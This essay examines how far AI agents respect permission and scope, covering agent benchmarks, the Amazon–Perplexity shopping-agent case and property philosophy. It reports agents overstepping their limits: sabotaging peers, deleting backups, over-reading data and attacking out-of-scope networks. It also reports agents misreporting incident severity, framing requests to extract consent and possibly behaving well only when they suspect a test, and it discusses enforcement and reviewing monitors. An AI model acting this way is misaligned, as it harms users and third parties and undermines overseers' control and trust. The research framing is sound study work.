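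Kanchi gave the agents a motive through their reward:

R = (1 − λ)S + λ(50 + (S − S′)/2)

S is the agent's own score, S′ is its peer's, and λ sets how competitive the reward is. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent is on course to score 0 while its peer is on course to score 100. The agent's reward will be 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it ruins the peer's work, S′ falls to 0 and its own reward rises to 50.

She ran three models 40 times each without any enforcement. Her counts can be combined into a table of all 120 runs.

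| | Peer missed its deadline | Peer did not miss its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent committed a breach | 29 | 25 |
| Agent committed no breach | 0 | 66 |

Every run with a missed deadline also had a breach, but only 29 of the 54 runs with a breach (54%) had a missed deadline. Avoiding all breaches would have prevented every missed deadline, but an agent that learned only from missed deadlines would have learned nothing from the other 25 runs. Some of the breaches in those runs may still have delayed the peer without making it late.

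Kanchi then tested two ways of enforcing the assignments: a program that refuses any action on a resource the agent has not been assigned, and a smaller model that reviews each action before it happens. Both stopped every breach, which the program does by definition. Without enforcement, the peer had missed its deadline in 15 of 40 runs with one model, 14 of 40 with another and none with the third. The peer never missed its deadline when the program was used, and missed it once in 120 runs with the reviewing model.

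In that run, an agent overstated the severity of its own incident and took the slot. It had touched only its own resource, so neither defense could block it. Kanchi counted five such misreports in the 240 runs with enforcement. She concludes that enforcing scope and preventing harm are different guarantees.

That is true of assignments that list only resources. But nobody had authorized the agent to lie about severity, and OpenAI's scope rule forbids deception unless the instructions explicitly allow it. If the assignment had required accurate reports, the misreport would also have been a breach. Ben's lost customers are a clearer case of harm without a wrong, because Ana can win them without lying.

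In a small demonstration, the reviewing model also made the opposite mistake, blocking a change to the peer's incident that would have helped the peer. Someone who cares only about harm would call this an error, but a strict consent rule would have required the agent to ask first.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no breaches in 100 runs between them. Some of those runs offered little temptation, but the newer models also committed no breaches in the condition where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each committed one in 9 runs out of 10. They cited harm or fairness in about 88% of their refusals, and ownership or scope in only about 28%. Sonnet 5.5 wrote that sabotaging its peer "would harm the other participant and isn't right".

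If those reasons explain the refusals, the same models might cross a boundary when they expect no harm, as on Ben's lawn. Kanchi did not test that. The closest evidence is from AuthorizationBench, where an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, exceeded its authorization in 16.3% of runs with harm and 16.8% of runs without it. Harm seems to have made almost no difference. The reasons a model writes down may not drive its choice. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

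### What changes when the prompt states the scope

Coding agents often work on a user's own computer, where they can delete almost anything. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

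They count an action as overeager if the user didn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. This adds a small test of impact to the permission test, so the robot's visit to Ben's lawn would not count. Their 500 scenarios contain traps of this kind, and a scenario qualified only if a scripted reckless agent fell into more of them than a scripted cautious one. In about 7,500 runs, the rate of overeager behavior was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code, so the surrounding software mattered more than the model.

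The researchers graded the traps by severity in advance, which gives a rough idea of how often breaches were dangerous. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, 64 of 500 runs were overeager, and 37 of those included a trap graded critical, such as deleting the only copy of a password.

While building the benchmark, they noticed that their wording affected the results. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph stating the scope of the user's consent.

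| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the paragraph | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

If the instructions state the scope of the agent's permission, the agent only has to compare each action with a written list, so the test measures obedience. Otherwise it has to work out what the user would allow. For example, if Ana tells a garden robot to "clear the ground" and doesn't mention the pear tree, the robot has to judge whether she would let it remove the tree. An agent can be good at following a list and bad at making this judgment, so a benchmark that always states the scope will make agents look safer than they are with users who don't state it.

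Writing the scope down is easy, but it may help much less than the table suggests. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where the style of the prompt, the number of files and other features also varied, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one. That 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Results from the smaller set were also unstable, since MiniMax's rate without the paragraph was 21.1% in one version of the test and only 6.6% in another.

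Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately left many boundaries unstated in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Each of their 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route, but also includes tempting extra steps that go too far in the data the agent reads, the tools it uses, the people or things it affects, or how long it keeps working. A language model revised the tasks, with instructions to soften prohibitions wherever the boundary was meant to be implicit. For example, "do not send anything" might become a request for a draft to review before anything goes out.

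In a test of 13 models over 25,207 runs, the models that completed at least 90% of their tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama models crossed one in fewer than 18% of runs, but they also completed far fewer tasks. The crossings were usually unnecessary, because for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without them.

For every model, the most common breach was reading more data than the task required. An impact measure would barely register this, because reading a file changes nothing. It is unknown whether the extra reading harmed anyone. Cao and colleagues had a language model match the breaches to data-protection and cybersecurity laws, and the most frequent match was the European rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. They do not claim that the agents broke these laws, and they did not measure any losses.

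### Who drew the line?

A breach rate is only as valid as the boundary used to measure it, and in these studies the person whose permission mattered seldom set that boundary.

| Study | Who drew the boundary | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | A language model, working from documented cases, with a second model checking | Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks |
| Kanchi | The researcher, in a written assignment | The assignment settles each case |
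| Qu and colleagues | Experts, whose scenarios a program then varied | Two people reviewed 50 runs |
| Cao and colleagues | A language model, working from published descriptions of agents' skills | One person reviewed 20 of the 648 tasks |

Kanchi's boundaries are the clearest, though she says real assignments are messier. The boundaries in the other papers leave room for dispute. In the 50 runs that Qu and colleagues had people review, their automatic rules flagged 25 as overeager, while the two reviewers flagged 15 and 19. The reviewers thought some of the flagged actions were defensible in context. They had seen the automatic verdict first, which probably made them more likely to agree with it.

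One of Cao's tasks shows how a boundary can be too narrow. A user asks an agent to set up a poll for a meeting, close it after four votes and report the winning time. She adds that the follow-up should suit "the team's familiarity with each other". In almost half the runs, the agent took an extra step that the benchmark counts as a breach, most often looking up the voters' profiles. A human assistant might reasonably do that to get the tone right. The next most common extra step, sending everyone calendar invitations in the user's name, is harder to defend.

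AuthorizationBench has the advantage of starting from complaints about real agents. But the user in its simulations is a language model with a fixed list of actions to refuse, and a real person in Emily's place might have allowed the agent to delete the promotions.

Apart from Kanchi's simulations, the studies mainly concern what the principal authorized. They therefore don't show how often agents infringe the rights of third parties like Ben, or whether those breaches do more harm than breaches of a user's instructions.

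### From simulated tasks to real ones

The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers built their tests. Cao and colleagues automatically accepted a task only if agents crossed the boundary in at least two of eight trial runs, and they describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how common such breaches are. Qu and colleagues turned off the usual prompts for users to confirm an action. AuthorizationBench limited runs to five minutes, so breaches that develop over days could not appear.

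The list of actions suggested to an agent can affect how often it does harm. In Kanchi's other simulation, two agents prepare software releases on a shared system. When the list left out sabotaging the other agent, no agent did it, even though the tool for it was available throughout. When the list included sabotage and stated its payoff, and the reward was competitive, three models did it in 18, 52 and 48 of 52 runs. Comparisons within a study, such as the 91 pairs in AuthorizationBench, are therefore more trustworthy than the overall rates.

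Serious breaches have happened outside simulations. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent that erased a company's production database and its backup in 2026. Kanchi cites Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that Claude models had compromised three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests because they wrongly treated everything they could reach as in scope.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for less dramatic cases and found 4,367 posts describing an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect, including by exceeding its authority. These counts don't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post and the automatic classifier missed about a third of the relevant cases. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered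 hardest to notice.

Public reports probably make breaches and harms seem to coincide more often than they do. A deleted database makes the news, but few people would write about an agent that read a file it did not need, and many would never find out.

### Does a harmless breach matter?

Zhang and colleagues think an agent that exceeds its scope does harm, because it weakens the user's control and trust and may leave the user answerable for something they never decided. There is some evidence that users feel this way. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students were often unhappy when it acted without first showing them what it would do, even if they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret".

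The students gave the agent wide freedom to search files and plan a schedule. They reacted most strongly to an email to a professor, rating their wish to approve it first at 4.65 out of 5 on average. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the email being irreversible and visible to others. An impact measure is also designed to penalize irreversible actions, so even people who care about permission may care about it most where impact is high.

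A more practical argument is that nobody can be sure beforehand which breaches will be harmless. Emily's agent was right that the messages were junk, but she found that out only after it had deleted them. If agents are wrong once in 50 times, about 20 of every 1,000 breaches they expect to be harmless will do harm. If the agent asks Emily first, she can stop a mistaken deletion before it happens.

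Many of these breaches, however, are small services that the user would have approved. Some of what the benchmarks count as breaches might fall within the agent's authority under the agency law that Riedl and Desai describe. Stopping to ask also takes the user's time and attention. A developer with limited time would do better to prevent the loss of passwords than to prevent an unnecessary look at a calendar.

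The practical argument seems the strongest of these, but it supports more caution about some actions than others. Emily can restore an archived thread, so archiving one without permission matters less than deleting it. On this argument, permission also matters only as a way to prevent harm. If the garden robot could be certain of leaving no mark on Ben's lawn, it would have no reason to stay off. Anyone who thinks it should still stay off must believe that using someone's property without permission can be wrong even when it does them no harm, as most people believe about the stranger's nap.

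### Training on permission or on impact

None of the four benchmark studies trained an agent, so they can't show whether an agent that learns to avoid breaches also avoids harm, or the reverse. Researchers could find out by training copies of the same model in different ways and testing them on the same new tasks.

Training agents to follow rules and training them to avoid harmful actions both look feasible. In *RLVP* (2026), agents rewarded only for results broke rules about how to work, such as having to read something before changing it, in nearly every episode. A penalty for breaking the rules reduced violations to almost zero, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. In a harder test, a penalty for harmful actions cut them to about a sixth, although the small model rarely completed the task with or without the penalty.

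The experiment would need at least three groups. One would receive only the task reward. The second would also be penalized for any action that the people entitled to decide had not allowed, and the third for its impact. Overman and Bayati's version of AUP is a possible impact penalty for language-model agents. It can use any scoring function in place of Q-values, and it adjusts the weight λ as the agent works instead of fixing it in advance.

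The groups should complete about the same share of ordinary tasks. Otherwise, one group might look safe only because it does little. In Cao's tests, software that made one model plan before acting cut its boundary crossings from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the success rate fell from 94% to 23%.

The most informative test tasks would be those where permission and harm come apart:

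- *A breach without harm*, such as crossing Ben's lawn. Does the group trained on impact respect his refusal?
- *A harm without a breach*, such as soil washing into the unowned pond. Does the group trained on permission avoid it?
- *Fair competition*, such as opening the shop. Does either group refuse work that it ought to do?

If each group did well on the first two kinds of task, designers could choose whichever training was cheaper. If each did well only on the kind it had trained for, designers would need both kinds of training. The third kind of task would show whether an agent had become too cautious.

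To avoid the problems with the existing benchmarks, a test should have the owners of the affected things say before each run what they allow, and have people who do not know their answers assess the losses. The test would also have to be large. If one group commits breaches in 20% of runs and another in 15%, researchers would need about 900 runs per group, each on a different task, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AuthorizationBench, by comparison, has 286 tasks.

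A final stage could train every group further to be helpful and then repeat the tests, since companies keep training their models to complete more tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training remained after further training for helpfulness. Respect for permission might be less durable, because an agent rewarded for helpfulness can often help more by doing something nobody asked for.

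## Whose consent counts, and to what

Suppose Ben shares his house with his sister, and she tells the garden robot that it may cross the lawn. Co-owners can usually each invite guests, but one person's refusal can outweigh another's invitation. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that police without a warrant could not search a home on a wife's consent while her husband was present and refusing. The court reasoned that an ordinary visitor would not feel free to walk in either. Software agents often face this kind of conflict because they do much of their work on computers that their users don't own.

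### The customer agrees and the shop refuses

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use the Amazon store. Customers sent the Assistant there anyway. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits so that Amazon could recognize and block them.

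In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) complained that the Assistant did not offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery, that Perplexity's terms allowed the company to collect customers' passwords and payment details, and that hiding the agent interfered with Amazon's security. The first two complaints are mostly about what is good for customers, who had chosen the Assistant. The third is about Amazon's control of its own store.

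Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Perplexity accesses customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." She relied on a 2016 case in which a rival social network collected data from Facebook with Facebook users' permission. The appeals court held that the rival also needed Facebook's permission because Facebook stored the data on its own servers, even though the users controlled it.

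The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it in March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and vacated it on August 4. The law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions, but only the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user had accessed the site. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability. The judges did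 not decide that a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal.

This ground is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether the access was authorized, whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether the result would change if a company had more control over its agent or its servers contacted the website directly. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling is therefore a poor guide for a designer. Perplexity might lose the next case if it moved the Assistant to its own servers, even though what the customer agreed to and what Amazon refused would be the same.

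Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorized agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". On this view the customers have consented twice, first to rules that exclude such agents and then to an agent. Courts often enforce terms that people had a chance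 to read, but for anyone who did not read the terms, the first consent would fail Singh's information condition.

Wu argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that courts should ask whose task an agent is carrying out, rather than which computer sends the request. An agent carrying out its user's task would presumptively have the user's right of access. It would lose that right if the company behind it used the visit for its own projects. Wu compares Amazon's objection to the police department policy in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a sergeant took money to look up a license plate. The policy forbade using the database for that purpose, but the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the anti-hacking law because he was entitled to use the database. Wu also notes that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites, so Amazon would suffer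 too if any website could make agents illegal just by objecting to them.

Wu makes a good case against treating such visits as hacking, but an agent may have reason to respect a refusal that no criminal law enforces. Wu in effect accepts this, since platforms would remain free to block agents, enforce their terms and close accounts. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), sees dangers on both sides. If websites can use contracts more aggressively to exclude people, people may have to check whether they have permission to use each service they visit. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and Goldman asks why the law should not support them.

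More information, such as how the Assistant communicates and how many customers read the terms, would settle some of this, but not how much control a shop should have over the tools its customers bring. Most people would let a shop turn away a customer's dog, but would object if it turned away a friend who reads the labels to a blind customer. A shopping agent resembles the friend in some ways and a crowd of strangers in others, and someone has to judge which resemblance matters. Until legislators or courts do so, a cautious agent can identify itself and stop when a site's owner refuses it, and its user can then shop by hand. However, this lets a dominant shop keep out agents that would help customers find better offers elsewhere.

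### What an instruction leaves out

Ana has the right to decide about her own pear tree, but the robot cannot tell from "clear the ground" what she has decided. It could try to rely on implied or hypothetical consent, or to infer permission from what it is able to do.

Implied consent is actual consent that a person gives by conduct. In an 1891 Massachusetts case, a ship's passenger held up her arm to a doctor who was vaccinating people on board, and later sued him for vaccinating her. The court held that her behavior had indicated consent, whatever she privately felt. Similarly, if Ana has driven four stakes to mark the corners of the shed and the pear tree stands between them, the robot can reasonably conclude that she wants the tree gone. Agency law reaches the same result, because the shed cannot be built there without removing the tree.

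Hypothetical consent is what a person would have said if someone had asked. Doctors often appeal to it when they operate on an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. You are not obliged to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have done so on Monday. If Dworkin is right, the operation is justified because it saves the patient's life when nobody can ask her. That justification doesn't apply to the robot if Ana is in the kitchen, where it can ask her. Even if it correctly predicts that she would give up the tree, acting on that prediction would mean making the decision for her.

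Permission inferred from access is the weakest of the three. Kanchi explains that access is usually too broad because organizations grant technical permissions by role and seldom change them, but assign work by task, and the tasks can change every hour. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even though the software allowed it.

The Claude models in Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure made this mistake. They assumed that everything they could reach was in scope, although, according to Kanchi, they had been told that the real systems were out of reach.

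Their inference would have been reasonable if the tests had been perfectly sealed. Suppose that of all the systems an agent might come across, 1% belong to the test, and that it can reach all of those. If it can never reach an outside system, then anything it reaches must be part of the test. But if a faulty setup leaves even 5% of outside systems open, the probability that a reachable system belongs to the test is

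0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The strength of the inference depends almost entirely on how reliably someone has closed off everything forbidden. Hardly anybody tries to do this in a garden or an office. Ben leaves his gate unlocked because he does not expect robots, so the unlocked gate is very little evidence that he would welcome one.

Information would close most of this gap, and Ana could supply it in one sentence. If the robot cannot reach her, someone has to decide how sure it should be before it acts. Suppose felling the tree is worth 20 to Ana if she would have approved, and costs her 300 if she would not. If p is the probability that she would approve, the robot gains on average only when

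p · 20 > (1 − p) · 300

or when p is above about 94%. The robot can improve its estimate of p by watching Ana. The formula, however, treats a mistake as a loss and nothing more. Anyone who thinks that Ana is also wronged when a robot decides about her tree should set the threshold higher, and no amount of watching Ana will reveal how much higher.

### Approving what belongs to someone else

Even if Ana clearly says yes, the robot may still lack permission, because she may be approving something that is not hers. Companies, for example, hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses. The client states which systems the testers may attack, and the testers cannot add others.

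In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to attack an isolated test network, all with the same authorized scope. Half of them could use an AI coding agent. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent went outside the scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the agent made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the other group made 8, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. Speed may explain some of the difference, since people with an agent can try many more things in eight hours. The people with the agent also scored more than twice as well on average, so banning agents would mean losing that improvement in performance.

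In one session, the agent suggested attacking a network outside the scope. The tester selected that option, and the agent treated the selection as authorization. It later recognized that the original scope didn't include the network, but continued because the tester had approved. Another tester refused a similar suggestion, and the agent obeyed. In a third session, the agent found an unauthorized network and tested it without asking.

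The tester who said yes had no power to waive the client's limits, just as Ana has no power to waive Ben's claim that her robot keep off his lawn. The agent had noticed the conflict but lacked a rule about whose approval counts. Such a rule could be fairly simple. The system would record who set each limit, and only that person, or someone with authority over them, could relax it. Yu and colleagues recommend that the network itself also block targets outside the scope, so that the limits hold even if both the agent and the tester forget them.

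An AI agent can sometimes rely on permission from someone who only appears to have the authority to give it. In agency law, if Ben introduces his gardener as the person in charge of the lawn, visitors may generally rely on the gardener's permission, even if Ben has privately told him to admit no robots. But the appearance of authority has to come from Ben, so it isn't enough for Ana to assure her robot that the gardener is in charge.

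Better records would therefore close this gap wherever someone has already settled who is entitled to what. Amazon and its customers disagree about that, so better records would not help in their case.

### What asking costs

Asking the right person seems the obvious remedy for unclear permission. In AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents exceed their instructions, Zhang and colleagues found that agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. Adjusted for the model, surrounding software, reasoning level and task subject, the odds of a breach were still 40% lower when the agent had asked.

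This correlation does not show that asking prevented breaches. Some tasks may both prompt a question and make the boundary easier to see. But agents may ask more often when a task is tempting or unclear, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit of asking. An experiment that randomly required or forbade questions could measure the effect of asking.

The simulated user also answered better than most people would, because it always refused proposals outside its authorization. Real users often agree without reading. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% of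 the students did not notice this.

People ignore some warnings more than others, however. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. The warnings' design, and how often they are false alarms, may explain much of the difference.

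In more recent data, 39.1% of the interventions the security testers made on their own initiative restricted what the agent was doing, compared with 6.7% of those they made in reply to the agent. This suggests that a person who only answers questions exercises less control than one who also watches. The situations differed, however, so it does not prove that the testers read the agent's requests carelessly.

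A question is worth less when the person answering approves carelessly, as the example of Ana's pear tree shows. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that Ana would approve, and that answering takes up some of her attention, worth 1.

| What the robot does | Average result for Ana |
|---|---|
| Fells the tree without asking | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 4 |
| Asks, and Ana always reads the question | 0.95 × 20 − 1 = 18 |
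| Asks, but Ana approves 80% of mistakes unread | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.8 × 300 − 1 = 6 |

If the robot were moving a bush that it could replant at a loss of 5, it would do slightly better by not asking, with 18.75 against 18. Asking about bushes also makes Ana less likely to read the question about the tree. The robot should save its questions for cases where the decision is hard to reverse or it cannot predict the answer.

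Further experiments could measure how quickly people stop reading the questions and which kinds they still read after a month, but they could not determine how much attention Ana's control over the garden is worth. She could decide that herself by telling the robot which matters to bring to her. Ben never agreed to supervise a robot, so it is less clear how many questions Ana's robot may ask him.

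### When the agent words the question

An agent that needs permission has a reason to word its requests so that people say yes. Suppose a designer rewards the robot for finishing its work and penalizes it for crossing Ben's lawn without consent. In training, it might find that Ben agrees 90% of the time to "May I pass through briefly?" and 30% of the time to a request that mentions the ruts. It will learn to send the first message, even if it has no intent to deceive, because the reward favors whatever wording gets consent.

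A robot can also get permission by asking repeatedly. If Ben has a 5% chance of giving in each time, independently, a robot that asks 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting permission. It could also ask Ben's sister because she is more easygoing. A person who pestered a neighbor like this would eventually feel embarrassed, but software can repeat a request with almost no effort.

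Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the way an agent frames a request may influence real users, though it could not influence their scripted user. The security tests show that an agent's descriptions guide people's decisions. One agent reported that it had run out of ways into the network, and the tester accepted this and stopped. Another tester got a similar report from the same model but told it to keep trying, and the agent got in. Neither agent seems to have been manipulating anyone, but both testers depended on an assessment that could be wrong. The tester who selected the forbidden network was also choosing from options the agent had presented.

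Designers can take some of this influence away from the agent. A separate program could write the request from a fixed list of facts, including the ruts, the drawbacks of refusing and what happens if the person does nothing. The system could treat a refusal as final until something relevant changes. It could also store the consent with the exact wording of the request, which Apeiron's five-part record omits, so that someone can later check what Ben was told. These measures do little if the robot chooses which facts the program receives.

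One test for manipulation is whether Ben would stand by his answer after learning how the robot obtained it. If the robot didn't mention the ruts, telling Ben about them would show whether he changes his answer. True statements are harder to judge. The robot might mention, correctly, that Ben's late mother was fond of Ana. Some people would see this as a relevant reminder and others as an attempt to exploit his grief. Knowing more about Ben would help the robot predict his reaction, but it wouldn't settle which kinds of influence leave a choice his own. That is a value judgment, and an agent that gains from Ben's consent is badly placed to make it.

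### Those who cannot answer

Suppose the flowerpot belongs to Ben's six-year-old daughter. She can own it, but the law would not let her give it away as an adult could. Her parents usually decide for her, and they have to act in her interest, not their own. If Ana offers Ben $50 for the pot, he should not keep the money for himself.

Guardians of an adult who has lost the ability to decide often try to choose what that person would have chosen, which lawyers call substituted judgment. For someone who never had settled views, such as a small child, guardians choose what is best for that person. Whether someone can consent also depends on the decision. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. American rules for medical research usually require a parent's permission and the child's agreement,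 if the child is old enough to give it. An agent could likewise ask the parent and still take the child's refusal seriously.

Animals are mostly property in law, so the robot needs only Ben's permission to brush his dog. But Ben cannot authorize cruelty, a limit based on the dog's welfare rather than its consent. Many US states let people leave money in trust for a pet and appoint someone to enforce the trust in court, which gives the animal something like a guardian. A dog can also object by backing away, and the robot can treat this as a reason to stop without treating calmness as consent.

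Trusteeship extends the same idea to people who do not exist yet. Suppose Ana has the house only for her lifetime, after which it passes to her grandchildren, including any born later. The traditional law of waste limits how far she may harm their interest in the property, so her own approval might not be enough to fell valuable trees. If a trustee holds the property instead, they must treat present and future beneficiaries impartially, and generally may not buy any of it personally, even at a fair price. In England, a court can approve a change to a trust on behalf of children and the unborn, usually only if the change benefits them.

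The rule against self-dealing is useful for AI agents. A robot building a shed should not also decide what is good for the child whose flowerpot is in the way. Someone without a stake in the shed should decide, and the robot should have to find out who that is.

Guardians and trustees can make better decisions with more information, such as medical facts or old letters that show what a patient wanted. But their task is different from giving or refusing consent. Ben can refuse for a bad reason or for none, while his daughter's guardian has to work out what is good for her, and people with different values will disagree about that. Designers liked the ownership rule because it seemed to spare an agent such judgments.

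The problem is hardest for future people in general. A trust document usually specifies who benefits and what the money is for, but nobody has written one for all future people. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions also affect who will be born. If a policy changes who meets and has children, the people born as a result would not have existed without it, so they may have no complaint that it made them worse off. A trustee for future people would have to decide whether that matters before acting on their behalf.

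## Things that nobody owns

A guardian can consent on behalf of Ben's daughter because the flowerpot is hers, but nobody can consent to what happens to the fish in the pond, because nobody has a right over them to waive. In Hohfeld's terms, everyone is at liberty to use the pond, but nobody has a claim that others leave it alone.

A designer could make the rule stricter and forbid the robot to affect anything without consent. If nobody owns the thing, however, everyone would have to consent. In *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke considered such a rule for acorns gathered under an oak. He believed that God had given the earth to all people in common, but he argued that if people had needed everyone's consent before eating, they would have starved despite having plenty of food around them.

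### Enough, and as good

Locke held instead that people come to own unclaimed things by working to get them. A fish in the ocean belongs to whoever catches it, and nobody else has to agree. He set two limits on this. The better known, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, is that there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others". Someone who takes a long drink from a river injures no one, because a whole river of the same water remains. The other limit is that people may take only what they can use before it spoils, so someone who lets fruit or venison rot has taken a neighbor's share.

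An agent could follow the proviso without asking anyone, which makes it a natural supplement to a consent rule. It works well for river water but badly for anything scarce. Nozick noticed that a strict reading might forbid people to take anything. Suppose Zoe is the first person to find no good land left. Yusuf, who took the last good piece, left her without enough, so he broke the proviso. Whoever took land before Yusuf then left him with nothing he could rightfully take, so that person broke it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier settler, back to the first. Nozick preferred a weaker version, which forbids taking something only if doing so leaves others worse off overall. An agent using that version would again need a baseline and some measure of how well off people are.

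The proviso also protects people who might want the fish, not the fish themselves. If nobody ever fishes in the pond, the robot can kill the fish and still leave others as much as they had any use for. The spoilage limit fits the case better, since the fish die without benefiting anyone. But Locke applied that limit to things people had taken for themselves, and the robot never takes the fish.

Locke could be relaxed about people taking things that nobody owned, partly because people work slowly. He wrote that "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all", so in the first ages of the world each person's share stayed small without anyone having to enforce a limit. Software that runs day and night in thousands of copies has no such natural limit.

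### Open access and commons with rules

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a hypothetical pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it but bears only a fraction of the loss from overgrazing. Suppose an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but destroys grass worth 3, a loss shared equally by ten herdsmen. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, so he adds the cow, although the group loses 2 overall. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture even though none of them has used anything without permission.

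Hardin's pasture is an example of open access, where anyone may take as much as they like, but many commons restrict use. In a later encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin confined the prediction of ruin to "unmanaged" commons. Some English villages protected their pastures by stinting, which limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals. Locke wrote that nobody could enclose part of an English common without the consent of the other commoners, because it was the joint property of a parish or country and not of all mankind.

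Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that users often manage a commons themselves. She and her colleagues compared 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well. The rules varied so much, with 27 kinds just for deciding who could belong, that Ostrom gave up looking for the best ones and described what lasting arrangements had in common. In these arrangements, users know who may take from the resource and where its boundaries lie, and most of the people affected can help change the rules. Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small but grow for repeated violations.

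A consent rule can work with an arrangement like this because an agent has someone to ask. If a cooperative controls a bay, an outsider's agent needs the cooperative's permission, and a member's agent has to stay within the member's share. In waters open to everyone, an agent has no share to stay within and no one to ask for permission.

### Five agents and a lake

Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Anyone may fish there, and five agents do so for five different principals. Together they could take 50 tonnes every month, or 10 each, because the other 50 would double to 100 again, but each agent tries to take 15.

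| Month | Stock if all five fish | Catch | Stock if one abstains | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

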